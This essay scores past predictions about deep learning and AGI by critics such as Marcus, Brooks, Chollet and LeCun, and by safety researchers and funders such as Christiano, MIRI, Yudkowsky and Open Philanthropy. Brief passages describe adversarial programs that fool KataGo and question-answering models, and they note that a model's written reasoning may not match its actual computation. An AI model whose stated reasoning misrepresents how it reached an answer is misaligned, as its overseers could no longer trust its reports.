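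Transfer has also improved but is still unreliable. Marcus cited an experiment in which adding one distracting sentence to a passage cut the average accuracy of sixteen question-answering models from 75% to 36%. Today's models are much harder to distract, but *Humanity's First Exam* showed that even the best of them sometimes solve three versions of a puzzle and miss the fourth. The stable-world limit is less severe because a model can now look up recent events, though its weights stop changing when training ends.

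Large neural networks are still hard to interpret. Marcus worried about the opacity of networks with millions or billions of parameters, and the largest now have more than a trillion. A model can write out its reasoning, but the written steps may not match the computation that produced the answer. Engineers still cannot guarantee how a network will behave in conditions they have not tested.

Networks also remain easy to fool. Marcus gave Go as an example of a stable world where deep learning should work best. In 2022 researchers trained a program to look for weaknesses in KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any human. The attacking program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, even though amateurs could beat the attacking program. Marcus complained that four years of research had produced no robust defence against such tricks, and after thirteen years there is still none.

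The predicted limit on causation is the only one that no result could refute. If a network answers causal questions correctly, a critic can still say that the answers came from its training text and that it has no inherent grasp of causes.

Marcus attributed most of these problems to networks doing well near their training examples and badly far from them. He illustrated this with a 1997 experiment in which he trained small networks to copy binary numbers but showed them only even ones. The networks copied some new even numbers correctly but failed on every odd one, answering 14 when he gave them 15. Even numbers in binary always end in 0, so training had never required the networks to output 1 as the last digit. A person would see that the rule was to copy the number.

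Scaling has mostly dealt with deep learning's weakness far from its training examples by widening the range of examples, so that more cases fall near them. Marcus considered a version of this, adding altered copies of existing examples, and expected it to help less in language than in vision. Engineers added more text instead, and language became the field where a wider range of examples helped most. Marcus also allowed that with infinite data and computing power there might be little need for any other technique, so the dispute is partly about how much data is enough. A proof of an open conjecture seems far from the training examples, but nobody has a good way to measure the distance.

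### Did deep learning need a supplement?

Marcus's remark that deep learning "may well be approaching a wall" had no date, so it gets the five-year limit for undated warnings. The warning was wrong because deep learning had not stalled by January 2023, and researchers had built GPT-3 and ChatGPT by then.

In a less famous passage, Marcus discussed a proposal by Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, to have networks learn from video by predicting the next frame, which requires no human labels. LLMs learn in the same way from text, with words in place of frames. Marcus thought the approach useful but saw "no advance there towards open-ended inference, interpretability or debuggability". He was right about interpretability and debuggability but wrong about inference, which did advance when networks were trained this way on text.

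Gary Marcus's main conclusion, that AGI requires deep learning plus something else, can't be settled until AGI exists. He never wanted to abandon deep learning, which he called "a terrific tool for some kinds of problems" in Nautilus' *Why Robot Brains Need Symbols*. His claim that it will be one ingredient of AGI looks more likely to be right than wrong.

The paper also proposed four challenges, which are better tests than its conclusion. In September 2019, only 20 months after the paper, a system called Aristo answered over 90% of the multiple-choice questions that had no diagrams on an American eighth-grade science exam, mostly thanks to language models. AI systems have partly met the challenge of learning many games with real transfer between them. No robot has shown that it can assemble arbitrary furniture or tents from the instructions. The last challenge is to watch any film and answer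 open-ended questions about the characters and their motives. Marcus told Communications of the ACM that he thought this was still beyond current AI.

Gary Marcus has a serious reply to anyone who concludes that he lost the argument. The failures he described have become rarer but have not gone away, and a system that is right 97% of the time can be useless for work in which nobody can check its answers. The companies that once promised to reach artificial general intelligence by scaling have also added search engines, calculators, programming languages and proof checkers to their networks, which they would not need if networks alone were enough. These tools are symbolic, and Marcus had been recommending combining symbolic tools with networks since 2001.

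*Two years later, deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges* (Marcus, 2024) applied this argument to retrieval, in which a program looks up documents and gives them to a model before it answers, and counted it as an import of symbolic techniques. In it, Marcus graded his own 2022 essay, which had repeated the warning about a wall, and marked most of its statements "still true". Some of them could hardly have been wrong, such as his response of "maybe, but maybe not" to Sam Altman's forecast that computers would soon read legal documents and give medical advice. He later conceded more clearly, in *Five ways in which the last 3 months*, that he had not anticipated in the essay how well a system like Deep Research, OpenAI's tool for writing researched reports, might work.

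The mathematical results of 2026 are the hardest test of Marcus's position. On 7 October, the day after OpenAI released a large batch of proofs, he wrote in *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao on OpenAI's giant math drop* (2026) that the system might be a real step toward AGI or might only be a clever use of the proof checker Lean "with no generality whatsoever". He said OpenAI had disclosed too little for anyone to tell. He particularly wanted to know whether the model had written the proofs in one go for Lean to check afterwards, or had worked back and forth with Lean.

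That was the right question, and the answer varies. For the local smoothing conjecture, the network had finished its argument before Lean checked it.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, is more favorable to Marcus. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced it on 20 November after months of work with the company's model Claude. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) reports that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean code and has passed several independent checks. Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages.

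Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" and listed what Claude had relied on: a brilliant mathematician to guide it, Lean, and mathlib, a library of over two million lines of formal mathematics that people had built up over years. Biology, business and robotics have nothing comparable, so he expects the success to carry over poorly to them. He compares the result to the chess computer Deep Blue's defeat of Garry Kasparov in 1997.

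On the strict ruling, the Riemann proof is the work of a hybrid system with human help, so Marcus can fairly claim it as an example. It fits his 2018 paper less well. In that paper, he assigned perceptual classification to deep learning, and inference and abstraction to symbolic systems. In the Riemann work, Claude and Alpöge supplied the ideas and Lean checked the steps, so the network did much of the inference that Marcus had assigned to symbolic systems. Most of the early hybrids he praised also had operations like those of a microprocessor built into the network, whereas today's models call ordinary programs from outside.

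His 2018 wording is broad enough to cover tool use, since he asked for deep learning and symbolic systems to be integrated without insisting on one design. He deserves credit for expecting symbolic systems to remain valuable when many enthusiasts thought networks would make them obsolete. But a model's use of a calculator does not show that networks cannot reason, and models also do well on some demanding problems without tools. The doubt about generality has weakened too. AI agents have improved very quickly on the freelance projects of the Remote Labor Index, which include work that no proof checker can judge, such as architectural drawings and animated videos.

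That leaves reliability as his best argument. Unreliability is evidence that models lack something, but it cannot show that the missing thing is symbolic. Both training and tools have made models more reliable, and if training alone solves the problem, his conclusion will be wrong.

### Brooks's dated predictions

Brooks (2018) published a list of forecasts, *My Dated Predictions*, on 1 January 2018 and promised to review it every year until 2050. He used "NET" for "no earlier than" a given year, "BY" for a deadline, and "NIML" for "not in my lifetime", which he defined as not before 2050. He gave no probabilities, so a Brier score can't be calculated for the list.

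A "no earlier than" (NET) forecast is wrong only if the event happens before the stated date. Someone who expects slow progress can therefore score many successes on events that never happen. Forecasts that set a latest date are better tests because they fail if the event comes late or never comes. Only six of the 14 entries on AI and robotics set a latest date, and three of those concern what academics and journalists would say about deep learning.

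Brooks correctly predicted that by 2020 the popular press would start to run stories saying the era of deep learning was over, though the stories were wrong about deep learning. Hao (2019) published one, *We analyzed 16,625 papers to figure out where AI is headed next*, in MIT Technology Review in January 2019. Hao tracked the words in paper abstracts over 25 years and found that a different technique had dominated each decade, which suggested that the 2020s would bring another. In the article's subheading, the era now "may come to an end", but in a copy that a blog posted on the day of publication, it "is coming to an end". Robitzki reported the finding for Futurism in *Time to Upgrade*.

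Brooks's most interesting forecast was that a generally agreed "next big thing" beyond deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and that papers about it already existed. Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, claims this as a success. LLMs became the centre of attention in 2023, and the transformer paper dates from June 2017. He says he was lucky with the date and had no idea it would be LLMs. As recently as the start of 2023, he thought it might be a combination of neural and symbolic AI.

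It is odd to say that LLMs lie beyond deep learning, because an LLM is a deep network trained by backpropagation. In the same scorecard, Brooks himself describes LLMs as built on such networks with many more layers. Still, he has a better defence than most forecasters who reinterpret their words, because he explained what he meant when he made the prediction. A commenter objected that the general idea of deep learning would not go away, just as heat engines had not disappeared with the steam engine. Brooks agreed, and said he meant that the hype around deep learning would burst and a new "poster child" would replace it. His test was whether applicants to the best graduate schools would mention the new thing more often than deep learning.

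On that reading LLMs qualify as the new poster child, although enthusiasm for deep networks grew when Brooks expected it to collapse. They don't qualify under the table's wording, so the forecast remains open until its window closes in 2027. A late success is unlikely if another of Brooks's predictions is right. In 2025 he forecast that researchers would explore replacements for today's artificial neurons, which follow a design from before 1960, but that no clear winner would emerge by 2036.

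His worst miss was in the text around the scorecard tables, so they leave it out. He wrote that no general intelligence would suddenly do all sorts of things that people can do, and that AI would consist of "point solutions for a long, long time to come". Within five years, one chatbot could translate, write code, summarise contracts and explain jokes, which made it more than a point solution, though short of human-level intelligence.

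Brooks expected conversational agents to be demonstrated in a laboratory no earlier than 2023 and deployed in 2025. They had to keep track of long-term context and avoid falling into recognisable patterns. In January 2026 he judged that he had been too optimistic, because LLMs lack a proper memory of past events and do not keep learning. He may have judged himself too harshly, because he applied a stricter standard than the one he had published. By 2025 popular chatbots could save notes about a user and draw on them months later, which arguably meets the original wording.

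Rodney Brooks was right to be cautious about household robots. He predicted that a robot able to get around almost any American home, including its steps and clutter, would be demonstrated in a lab no earlier than 2026, sold as an expensive product no earlier than 2030, and sold at an affordable price no earlier than 2035. In January he knew of no such demonstration. Companies have since begun to sell cleaning by humanoid robots and take orders for cheap household robots, but these robots can be sold without being able to get around almost any home.

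Brooks (2026) returned to the list that summer in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* and still saw no demonstration. He wrote that the two product dates were "in real danger". This is odd, because slow progress can only make NET dates safer. He evidently treats them as estimates of when the products will arrive, and expects them to prove too optimistic. He also judged two forecasts for 2028 early, deciding that robots able to give old people physical help with several daily tasks, or to carry a parcel from a van into a house, would not be in use before then. Seven of his entries on AI and robotics remain open, the earliest dated 2030.

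In January 2025 Brooks added a category called "hemming and hawing", for events that seem to have happened early but in a different form from what people had promised. His main example is the driverless taxi. In 2018 he said that a service with arbitrary pick-up and drop-off points, even in a limited area, would come no earlier than 2032. Waymo already offers its customers something that looks very much like this. Brooks objects that remote staff still advise the cars when they get stuck and that gig workers go out to close doors passengers leave open.

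The objection has substance, but the 2018 entry did not mention remote staff. The original post contains a better defence. Brooks wrote there that the milestones concern "viable sustainable businesses", not demonstrations, so a service that loses money would not refute the forecast. A scorer who sticks to that test can ignore the new category. Brooks also relaxed his definition when doing so made his own forecast harder to get right. He now counts services with remote operators when scoring his forecast that 50 large American cities would not have driverless taxis before 2028, and he still expects to be right.

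### Five critics with one claim each

Lake, Tomer Ullman and two colleagues argued in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016) that machines needed causal models of the world and some built-in grasp of physics and psychology. They illustrated the gap between machine and human learning with the Atari game Frostbite, which DeepMind's network had played for about 924 hours and the human player for about two. In 2021 a program called EfficientZero beat the typical human score, averaged over 26 Atari games, after two hours of practice on each. It did so by learning a model of each game and planning with it, which is partly what Lake and colleagues had asked for. But on Frostbite it scored about 300, compared with more than 4,000 for the human player.

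Lake later published evidence against one of his own doubts. In 2023 he and Baroni reported in *Nature* that a standard transformer could combine familiar instructions in new ways about as well as people, after they trained it on many small exercises of that kind. This overturned the pessimistic reading of their 2017 experiment, though the special training suggests that the architecture alone was not enough.

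François Chollet made the boldest claim of the group in *The limitations of deep learning* (2017). He wrote that even with millions of descriptions of software products and the source code for each, you could not train a deep learning model to read a description and write the program. He also said that deep learning could not do long-term planning or scientific reasoning, however much data it had. Coding agents now routinely write working software from a description, so on any ordinary reading Chollet was wrong about programming. A strict scorer could call these agents hybrids because they run and test their code as they go, but the network still writes the program.

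Chollet's 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence* was more careful and has held up better. It introduced ARC, a set of puzzles in which the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Chollet wrote that no existing machine learning technique seemed able to approach it. That remained true for five years, during which models hundreds of times larger than GPT-2 scored barely any higher. In December 2024, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with far more computation. Chollet called this a genuine breakthrough but denied that o3 was AGI, since it still failed some very easy puzzles. He takes the result as evidence that the new reasoning methods worked where scaling alone had not. In 2025 he co-founded Ndea, a laboratory that uses deep learning to guide a search for programs,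 the approach he had favoured in 2017.

Judea Pearl, who developed much of the mathematics of cause and effect, told *Quanta Magazine* in 2018 that deep learning's achievements amounted to "just curve fitting". He argued that correlations cannot, without further assumptions, show what would happen if you intervened. For example, a falling barometer is correlated with storms, but pushing its needle down does not cause one. This seemed to imply that a network that only observes data could not answer causal questions, but in 2023 Emre Kıcıman and colleagues found that a method based on GPT-4 correctly identified which of two variables caused the other in 97% of a standard set of cases.

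Pearl's theorem still holds, because a model's training text contains more than observations, including writing by people who understand barometers. Pearl accepted this loophole in 2023, and was one of the few critics to say exactly which step of their argument did not apply. It remains unclear how well LLMs can discover causes that nobody has written about.

Adnan Darwiche, Pearl's colleague at UCLA, argued in *Human-Level Intelligence or Animal-Like Abilities?* (2018) that neural networks fit functions, each of which answers one kind of question, whereas a model of a situation can answer many kinds. On this view, networks would do well at perception, as animals do, but would need explicit models for reasoning. LLMs are hard to fit into this scheme because each is technically a single function from text to text, yet it answers an unlimited variety of questions, including ones that require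 reasoning. Darwiche still works on logical methods, including ways to explain a trained classifier's decisions, and has not announced a change of view comparable to Pearl's.

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, argued in *Artificial Intelligence: A Guide for Thinking Humans* (2019) that systems without humanlike understanding would stay brittle, failing when a situation changed in ways that would not trouble a person. This claim has held up better than the other four, though it is also the vaguest. Mitchell has kept testing it. In a 2025 study of puzzles similar to ARC, Mitchell and colleagues found that o3 could match people's accuracy when given the grids as text, but the rules it stated relied on superficial features more often than people's did.

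### LeCun and Bengio

LeCun and Yoshua Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton for their work on neural networks, and both thought those networks needed major changes. They differ from the other critics because, under the lenient ruling, a new architecture would still count as deep learning if engineers trained it by adjusting its weights. It would therefore support the claim that deep learning is sufficient, even if it replaced the transformer. LeCun and Bengio could thus be right that LLMs are not enough without giving Marcus any support.

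LeCun made his best prediction in a 2016 lecture, where he compared intelligence to a cake. Learning without labels was the bulk of it, learning from labelled examples was the icing, and reinforcement learning was the cherry on top. Four years before GPT-3, this was a fair outline of how engineers would make the first chatbots, which learned mainly by predicting text, then from example answers, then from rewards. But he expected machines to acquire common sense mainly from video, and the breakthrough came from text.

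LeCun has continued to underestimate how much models can learn from text. In January 2022 he said that no amount of text would teach a machine that an object on a table moves when you push the table, because nobody writes such things down. By the end of that year, ChatGPT could say that the object moves. In late 2025 LeCun left Meta to start a company that builds "world models", networks that learn to predict how a physical scene will change. Current models' weakness in visual perception, which caused most of their errors in *Humanity's First Exam*, gives his view some support. His central claim, that LLMs are a dead end on the way to human-level AI, is still unsettled.

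Bengio said in a December 2019 lecture that deep learning had managed only fast, intuitive thinking, which psychologists call System 1, and not slow, deliberate thinking, or System 2. He wanted networks that could reason step by step and cope with situations unlike their training, and he thought they could learn to do this without a separate symbolic engine. He defended that view against Marcus in a public debate in Montreal the same month.

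The reasoning models that arrived in 2024 are close to what he described. They work through problems in steps, take longer on harder ones, and do all of it with a single network. He was less accurate about how they would be built. He expected to need new architectures that would represent the world as a small number of causal variables, but engineers took an ordinary transformer and rewarded it for chains of steps that ended in correct answers. He was half right, and the half he got right was the one he and Marcus disagreed about.

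Bengio also shortened his timeline. In July 2023 he told a US Senate committee that he and others had once thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, but that it could now arrive within a few years or decades. LeCun saw the same systems and continued to argue that they lacked something essential.

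## Scoring the AI safety researchers and their funders

AI safety researchers made fewer forecasts about deep learning than its supporters or critics. They were mostly asking whether people could control AGI, and many chose their projects for reasons unrelated to how they thought it would be built. The statements most worth scoring come from Paul Christiano, from MIRI and its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, and from Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025), a foundation that has funded much of the field's work.

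### Messy and principled AGI

Christiano and MIRI began as collaborators. In 2013 he was developing ideas about probability and logic from a MIRI workshop, according to the transcript in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013). By 2016 he and MIRI disagreed about which kind of AGI to prepare for.

"Messy" AGI comes from a search. Gradient descent, which trains a neural network by repeatedly making small adjustments to its weights, finds something that performs well without anyone having to understand why. "Principled" AGI would follow a theory that its designers understand, as a simple chess program does. The program considers each possible move, assumes the opponent will make the strongest reply, and picks the move with the best result. If it makes a strange move, the programmer can find out why.

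MIRI wanted an account of that kind for intelligence in general, and thought mainstream AI researchers were learning little about the hard parts. For example, engineers might train a network to guess well whether mathematical statements are true without learning how a reasoner ought to assign probabilities to statements it can't yet prove or refute. People still wouldn't understand how the network handles that problem, and would have no better reason to trust it.

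Christiano suspected that the details of good reasoning were as untidy as biology. He took the success of deep learning as evidence that machines acquire such details better by learning them than by having programmers specify them. He therefore looked for a general way to turn whatever technique worked best into an equally capable system that served people. Supervision under this plan could be slow and expensive if people checked only a small share of the system's decisions. They could then spend a day on a decision that took the system a second, and other AI systems could help them.

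MIRI preferred principled designs but did not predict that they would come first. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran MIRI in 2013, said in the transcript that the fastest route to AGI was probably "some massive kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms". He compared MIRI's approach to writing autopilot software, which engineers design differently from the start because they need guarantees about its behaviour. Dario Amodei asked whether a vision system built like a neural network would already be unsafe as a component. Yudkowsky was "basically happy" to include one if people understood the learning algorithm, but he was much more nervous about learned components that could control how a system modified itself. The transcript predates the 2016–2019 period scored here, but it helps in interpreting what MIRI wrote later.

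### Christiano's 10%

On 19 November 2016 Christiano put the chance that people would build prosaic AGI at more than 10%, and he knew of no convincing argument against the possibility. He also thought that if prosaic AGI was possible, there was a significant chance of roughly human-level AI within 10 to 20 years. He therefore concluded that prosaic AGI should probably be the largest focus of alignment research.

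He argued partly that the work could start immediately, because nobody knew how to make any powerful learning system pursue what people want, and learning the details of the final design would not change that. He also argued that knowing the right design in advance would speed up the work by a factor of at most 1/q, where q is the probability of the most likely design, because researchers could work on that design anyway. If q is 25%, the work would go at most four times faster.

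The rest of the case depended on how much the work would matter. Christiano guessed that an hour of alignment research was worth perhaps ten times as much if AI arrived within 15 years than if it arrived later. If AI has a probability p of arriving early, and an hour of work is worth k times as much in that case, then the early case accounts for this share of the work's expected value:

pk / (pk + 1 − p).

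With p at 10% and k at 10, the share is 1/1.9, or 53%. A researcher who was 90% sure that AI would come later could still reasonably treat the early case as the larger part of the problem. The result depends heavily on k, which was a guess. If an hour is worth the same in both cases (k = 1), the share falls to 10%.

Some MIRI researchers thought that nobody could align prosaic AGI. Christiano replied that showing this would require ruling out every possible solution, and that no existing argument came close. If they were right, he wanted to find out early. Researchers could not fix the problem quickly after building AGI, so governments and companies would have to coordinate to avoid a catastrophe.

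His forecast is hard to score because he said only that the probability of prosaic AGI was "more than 10%", which was enough to justify his research. Prosaic AGI is almost the same thing as the sufficiency claim, which leans towards true on the lenient ruling. If he had said exactly 10% and prosaic AGI arrived, his squared error would be 0.81. But someone who believed 60% could also have truthfully written "more than 10%", so there is no way to know his actual estimate. He was right to take the possibility seriously at a time when many prominent researchers, including Hinton, were calling for new methods.

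He thought prosaic AGI with superhuman abilities would most likely come from reinforcement learning, because other methods would need new ideas to exceed human performance. He did not foresee in that essay that the first broadly competent models would learn mainly by predicting text. But reinforcement learning later drove much of the improvement in mathematics and coding, so his prediction was partly right.

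The research itself produced a lasting training method. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind trained networks on people's judgements of which of two short video clips showed better behaviour. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 such comparisons. OpenAI later used a version of this method to train ChatGPT. The method therefore worked on much larger networks than the ones researchers had first tested it on, as the case for working on existing methods had implied. It may still fail on systems whose work people can't judge.

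### MIRI's estimates and its changes of plan

MIRI changed its expectations early, announcing in *2017 Updates and Strategy* (April 2017) that its senior staff now thought shorter timelines more likely. On average, its researchers gave AGI a "moderately higher" probability of arriving before 2035 than they had a year or two earlier. They still had no consensus, and their combined estimate left a medium-to-high probability that AGI would not exist by 2035.

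Most of the reasons MIRI's staff listed were about the field rather than its methods. AI was attracting more money and talent, leading laboratories had made AGI their stated goal, and their work was starting to look profitable. The exception was AlphaGo, which they did not see as a large conceptual advance. They were impressed that existing techniques had run into "surprisingly few obstacles" when scaled up to professional Go, and they lowered their estimate of how many significant conceptual breakthroughs machines would need to rival people in other domains.

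Both changes were in the right direction, judging by what has happened since. MIRI also made them sooner than most. The 2016 survey respondents who answered again in 2019 had not moved their date for high-level machine intelligence any earlier. But MIRI did not say how many breakthroughs it had expected before or after AlphaGo, and "medium-to-high" could mean 50% or 80%. The forecast for 2035 is still open and will be nearly impossible to score even then.

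MIRI was more exact about its own research. Nate Soares, who led the organisation, predicted its progress in each area on a scale from 1 to 5. MIRI (2018) reported that his predictions for 2017 were correct for decision theory (3) and for how an agent can model a world that contains it (2). They were far too low for delegating to a more capable agent, where Soares had predicted 1 and MIRI reported 4. MIRI graded its own progress, and it had changed the categories since Soares made the predictions. Still, a similar number for AGI by 2035 would have been far more useful to a scorer.

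In July 2016, MIRI described a new machine-learning agenda as most useful if advanced AI was relatively near and developed fairly directly from current techniques. MIRI's updated estimate in April 2017 gave more weight to those scenarios, but it did less work on the agenda that year because the agenda's problems seemed "less obviously tractable" than those in its other research, and the researchers working on it moved to other projects.

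MIRI put the effort into new and mostly secret research, which involved much more programming. In 2018 it described one aim of this work as finding new foundations for optimisation that people could understand from the start, as an alternative to gradient descent. This was consistent with its forecast, since someone who expects neural networks to reach AGI soon and thinks that nobody can make them safe has a good reason to look for a replacement. But the replacement would have to be ready in time and work about as well.

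In December 2020 MIRI announced that progress on a line of research had been too slow and that it was moving away from it. Its spending fell from $7.7 million in 2020 to $5.4 million in 2022, according to *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* (2025). In the discussion below that post, Duncan Sabien, a MIRI employee, said an ambitious research push in 2020 and 2021 had been the right bet at the time but had produced essentially nothing. According to the post, MIRI focused mainly on technical research from 2000 to about 2022. Since then it has mainly tried to warn the public and help governments stop the race to build superintelligent AI.

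| Change | Reason MIRI gave | Did MIRI attribute it to deep learning's success? |
|---|---|---|
| Higher odds of AGI before 2035 (April 2017) | More money, talent and profit in AI, and AlphaGo's success without new concepts | Partly |
| Less work on the machine-learning agenda (2017) | The problems seemed less tractable | No |
| New, mostly secret research (2017–2018) | Promising ideas, and a wish for systems that people could understand | Only as something to find an alternative to |
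| End of that research (2020) | Slow progress | No |
| Turn to policy and public warning (from about 2022) | A solution seemed unlikely to arrive in time, and laboratories were racing ahead | Indirectly |

The clearest case of MIRI changing its mind because a technique had worked came in April 2017, and the technique was AlphaGo. MIRI's later changes of mind are better evidence of its hopes for its own research than of its view of neural networks.

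### What Yudkowsky expected

Critics of Yudkowsky say he dismissed neural networks and has never properly explained why he changed his mind. Some of his defenders say he always thought networks could work and objected only that they would be unsafe. Both groups cite texts from 2008, which are too old to score but affect how people read the later ones.

In a blog post that year called "Logical or Connectionist AI?", Yudkowsky wrote that neural networks had been failing to produce real AI for 30 years. He added at once that he did not think this fact "licenses any conclusions in particular", so the remark was not a forecast of more failure. He was objecting to people who still sold a decades-old idea as a revolution. In the same post he praised a robotics project that used a neural network, because its designers had copied a part of the brain whose workings they understood. But his objection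 went beyond marketing, since he also called himself "no fan of neurons" in a reply to a reader.

The argument about safety is also well supported. In a 2008 book chapter, he accepted that neural networks had grown more powerful over the decades, but objected that their users could not see how they made decisions. He feared that the field would have many powerful techniques and no way to build a safe system from them. This is a reason to hope that neural networks don't win out over other approaches, but it doesn't show whether he expected them to.

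Eliezer Yudkowsky made few firm predictions in his posts from 2017. In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, published in October, he argued that no single event would make it clear to everyone that AGI was near, and wrote that it was hard to guess how many more insights AGI would need. In a post on AlphaGo Zero the same month, he cited the program's rapid improvement with a fairly simple design as support for his view that AI could overtake people quickly. He did not predict in either post whether deep learning would reach AGI.

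Yudkowsky was more definite in 2021, in a written conversation with Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, in which they discussed who had foreseen the success of OpenAI's language models. Yudkowsky credited Amodei with "something like an advance prediction" and could recall none of his own from 2008 to 2015 about which abilities AI would gain before AGI. He also said he was not convinced that engineers could get human-equivalent performance by extending the GPT design to 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, about 1,700 times as many as GPT-3, and training it on 10¹³ samples. Laboratories have since used that much text, but the largest known networks are still far smaller, so nobody has tested his doubt at the scale he specified.

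In March 2023 Yudkowsky told the podcaster Lex Fridman that he used to say that stacking more layers of transformers would not lead all the way to AGI. He then said that GPT-4 was "past where I thought this paradigm is going to take us", and agreed when Fridman asked whether his intuition had been wrong. This admission counts against the defence that he had only ever worried about safety.

Yudkowsky had believed that larger transformers would not reach AGI and that they would stop improving somewhere below the level of GPT-4. Only the second belief has failed. The transformer did not exist until June 2017, so he must have formed both beliefs after that, and he did not say in the interview what he thought of deep learning in 2016. In a talk the same year as the interview, he guessed that AI smarter than humanity would take between zero and two more breakthroughs as large as the transformer.

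The most damaging claim about Yudkowsky's record is one commenter's recollection. In the discussion below *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, the commenter wrote that Yudkowsky had said in a Facebook group, around 2015 or 2016, that symbolic AI was more likely than deep learning to lead to AGI. If so, he would have favored the less successful approach just as deep learning took off. The commenter had told the story several times, with dates ranging from 2015 to 2017, and once described the memory as vivid. Another participant called the claim "made up" and quoted the 2008 post, in which Yudkowsky wrote that traditional symbolic systems would never become generally intelligent, even on "a computer the size of the moon". Someone else asked for the original message.

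In January 2026 the commenter tracked down the old Facebook exchanges and added a correction to each of their comments, admitting that they had "misremembered some important details" and asking readers to treat the earlier account as unreliable. Few people check their memories this carefully in the middle of an argument, and the commenter deserves credit. The claim about symbolic AI should now be dropped. Yudkowsky had rejected both neural networks and symbolic AI as the field practised them, but the claim seemed plausible partly because many people assume that anyone who doubted neural networks in those years favoured symbolic AI.

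Not all errors about Yudkowsky's record have come from one forum thread. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, a 2022 critique, covered his earlier predictions about how suddenly AI would advance. Its author later added that one of the examples needed further caveats or should perhaps be left out, because readers had pointed to a more favourable interpretation of his argument.

The surviving evidence suggests that Yudkowsky did not expect symbolic AI to succeed, and that at some point after mid-2017 he came to doubt that larger transformers would reach AGI. Whether they will is still an open question, but he also expected them to stall early, and he was wrong about that. His known statements from 2016 to 2019 give no probability or date for deep learning, so he gets no formal score on whether it would be sufficient for AGI. The 2023 admission can't be scored instead, because it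 is a recollection, though it is more believable than most because people rarely invent memories that make them look worse.

Sabien argues that none of this matters much, because the choice between deep learning and symbolic AI "was never a crux" for Yudkowsky or MIRI. Sabien says they thought any sufficiently powerful system would be very hard to align, and that networks nobody understands make the problem worse. That may well describe their view of the danger, but it is less convincing as an account of their research. MIRI spent years trying to understand intelligence well enough to design it, and the value of that work depended on whether gradient descent would produce it first.

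### Open Philanthropy's 10%

In 2016 Holden Karnofsky, who then led Open Philanthropy, wrote that there was at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years. By "transformative" he meant AI that would change the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution. He said that without that estimate, AI would probably still have been one of the foundation's areas of work, but a less important one.

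The forecast runs until 2036 and is still open, since AI has not yet changed the world on that scale. The first decade hardly tests it. If the chance is exactly 10% over 20 years and the same every year, it is about 5% over the first ten, which gives a squared error of 0.003 if the event does not happen in that time. The forecast also fits very different beliefs about the median. Under the same assumption, a 10% chance within 20 years implies an even chance within about 132 years, but someone who expected transformative AI in 2030 could also have said "at least 10%".

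Karnofsky's figure was not unusual. The median in one half of the 2016 expert survey was also 10% within 20 years, though the survey asked about high-level machine intelligence. Open Philanthropy stood out because it spent money on the possibility. It increased its support for MIRI from $500,000 in 2016 to $1.25 million in 2017, according to MIRI. In 2017 it also committed $30 million to OpenAI over three years, mainly in the hope of influencing how the laboratory handled safety. These grants don't show that Open Philanthropy expected deep learning to be enough, and Karnofsky's forecast did not depend on any particular method.

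### Yudkowsky's charge and the replies

Yudkowsky remembers Open Philanthropy very differently. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs* (Yudkowsky, 2025), published in December 2025, he asked people with inside knowledge to correct him if he was wrong. He believed that Open Philanthropy and its allies in Oxford had expected AGI much too late and underestimated the danger, and that these beliefs had controlled funding and displaced better ones. His main evidence on timing was a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, who estimated the computation AGI would need by comparison with biology and put the median arrival date about 30 years away. He recalled staff telling him that the report represented the view they would use to judge MIRI's funding requests.

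Yudkowsky also said he would change his mind if he saw evidence that, before ChatGPT came out, people with shorter timelines or greater fears had controlled substantial funding, or that the foundation had used its reputation to promote their views. He did not think it was enough that staff had been free to disagree, or that the foundation had conceded a 10% chance by 2036. He compared such a concession to a man in an expensive suit telling passengers on a sinking ship that there is a 10% chance of it taking on enough water to sink within a week.

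One reply came from a researcher who had worked at a Berkeley centre that Open Philanthropy funded. The researcher accepted that a median of about 30 years fairly described the organisation around 2020, but doubted that it had much effect on grants for technical research, because funders usually prefer to act on scenarios in which AI comes soon, where their money can make more difference. The researcher also remembered asking someone at Open Philanthropy for an opinion and getting no answer, because the staff member did not want grantees to adapt their beliefs to the funder's.

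Another commenter went further, writing that most of the foundation's AI safety money had gone to work aimed at shorter timelines and higher risks than Yudkowsky described, and that many of the staff held such views themselves. They quoted Karnofsky's 2016 text as evidence. They argued that the foundation's programme would have looked completely different if it had just done what was best assuming AI was more than 30 years away.

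In early 2023, two months after ChatGPT came out, the foundation released a report by Tom Davidson that pointed to shorter timelines. In the replies, the researcher who had worked in Berkeley thought it unlikely that the foundation had held the report back until the subject became respectable. Such reports usually took more than a year to produce, the researcher argued, and a large, slow organisation would probably not have changed its strategy, told its staff and polished a report in two months.

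Some of the testimony favours Yudkowsky. One person remembered a confidential talk in 2018 at which people close to the foundation took short timelines seriously but did not want to say so in public, for fear of drawing others into AI. If that is accurate, the foundation's circle was more concerned than the published record suggests. Another person repeated a rumour that the foundation had kept MIRI at a distance because academics regarded it as a group of cranks. Yudkowsky doubted that the grants had helped. He argued that researchers know what their funders want to hear, and that people who receive money "just in case" tend to write papers that do more harm than good.

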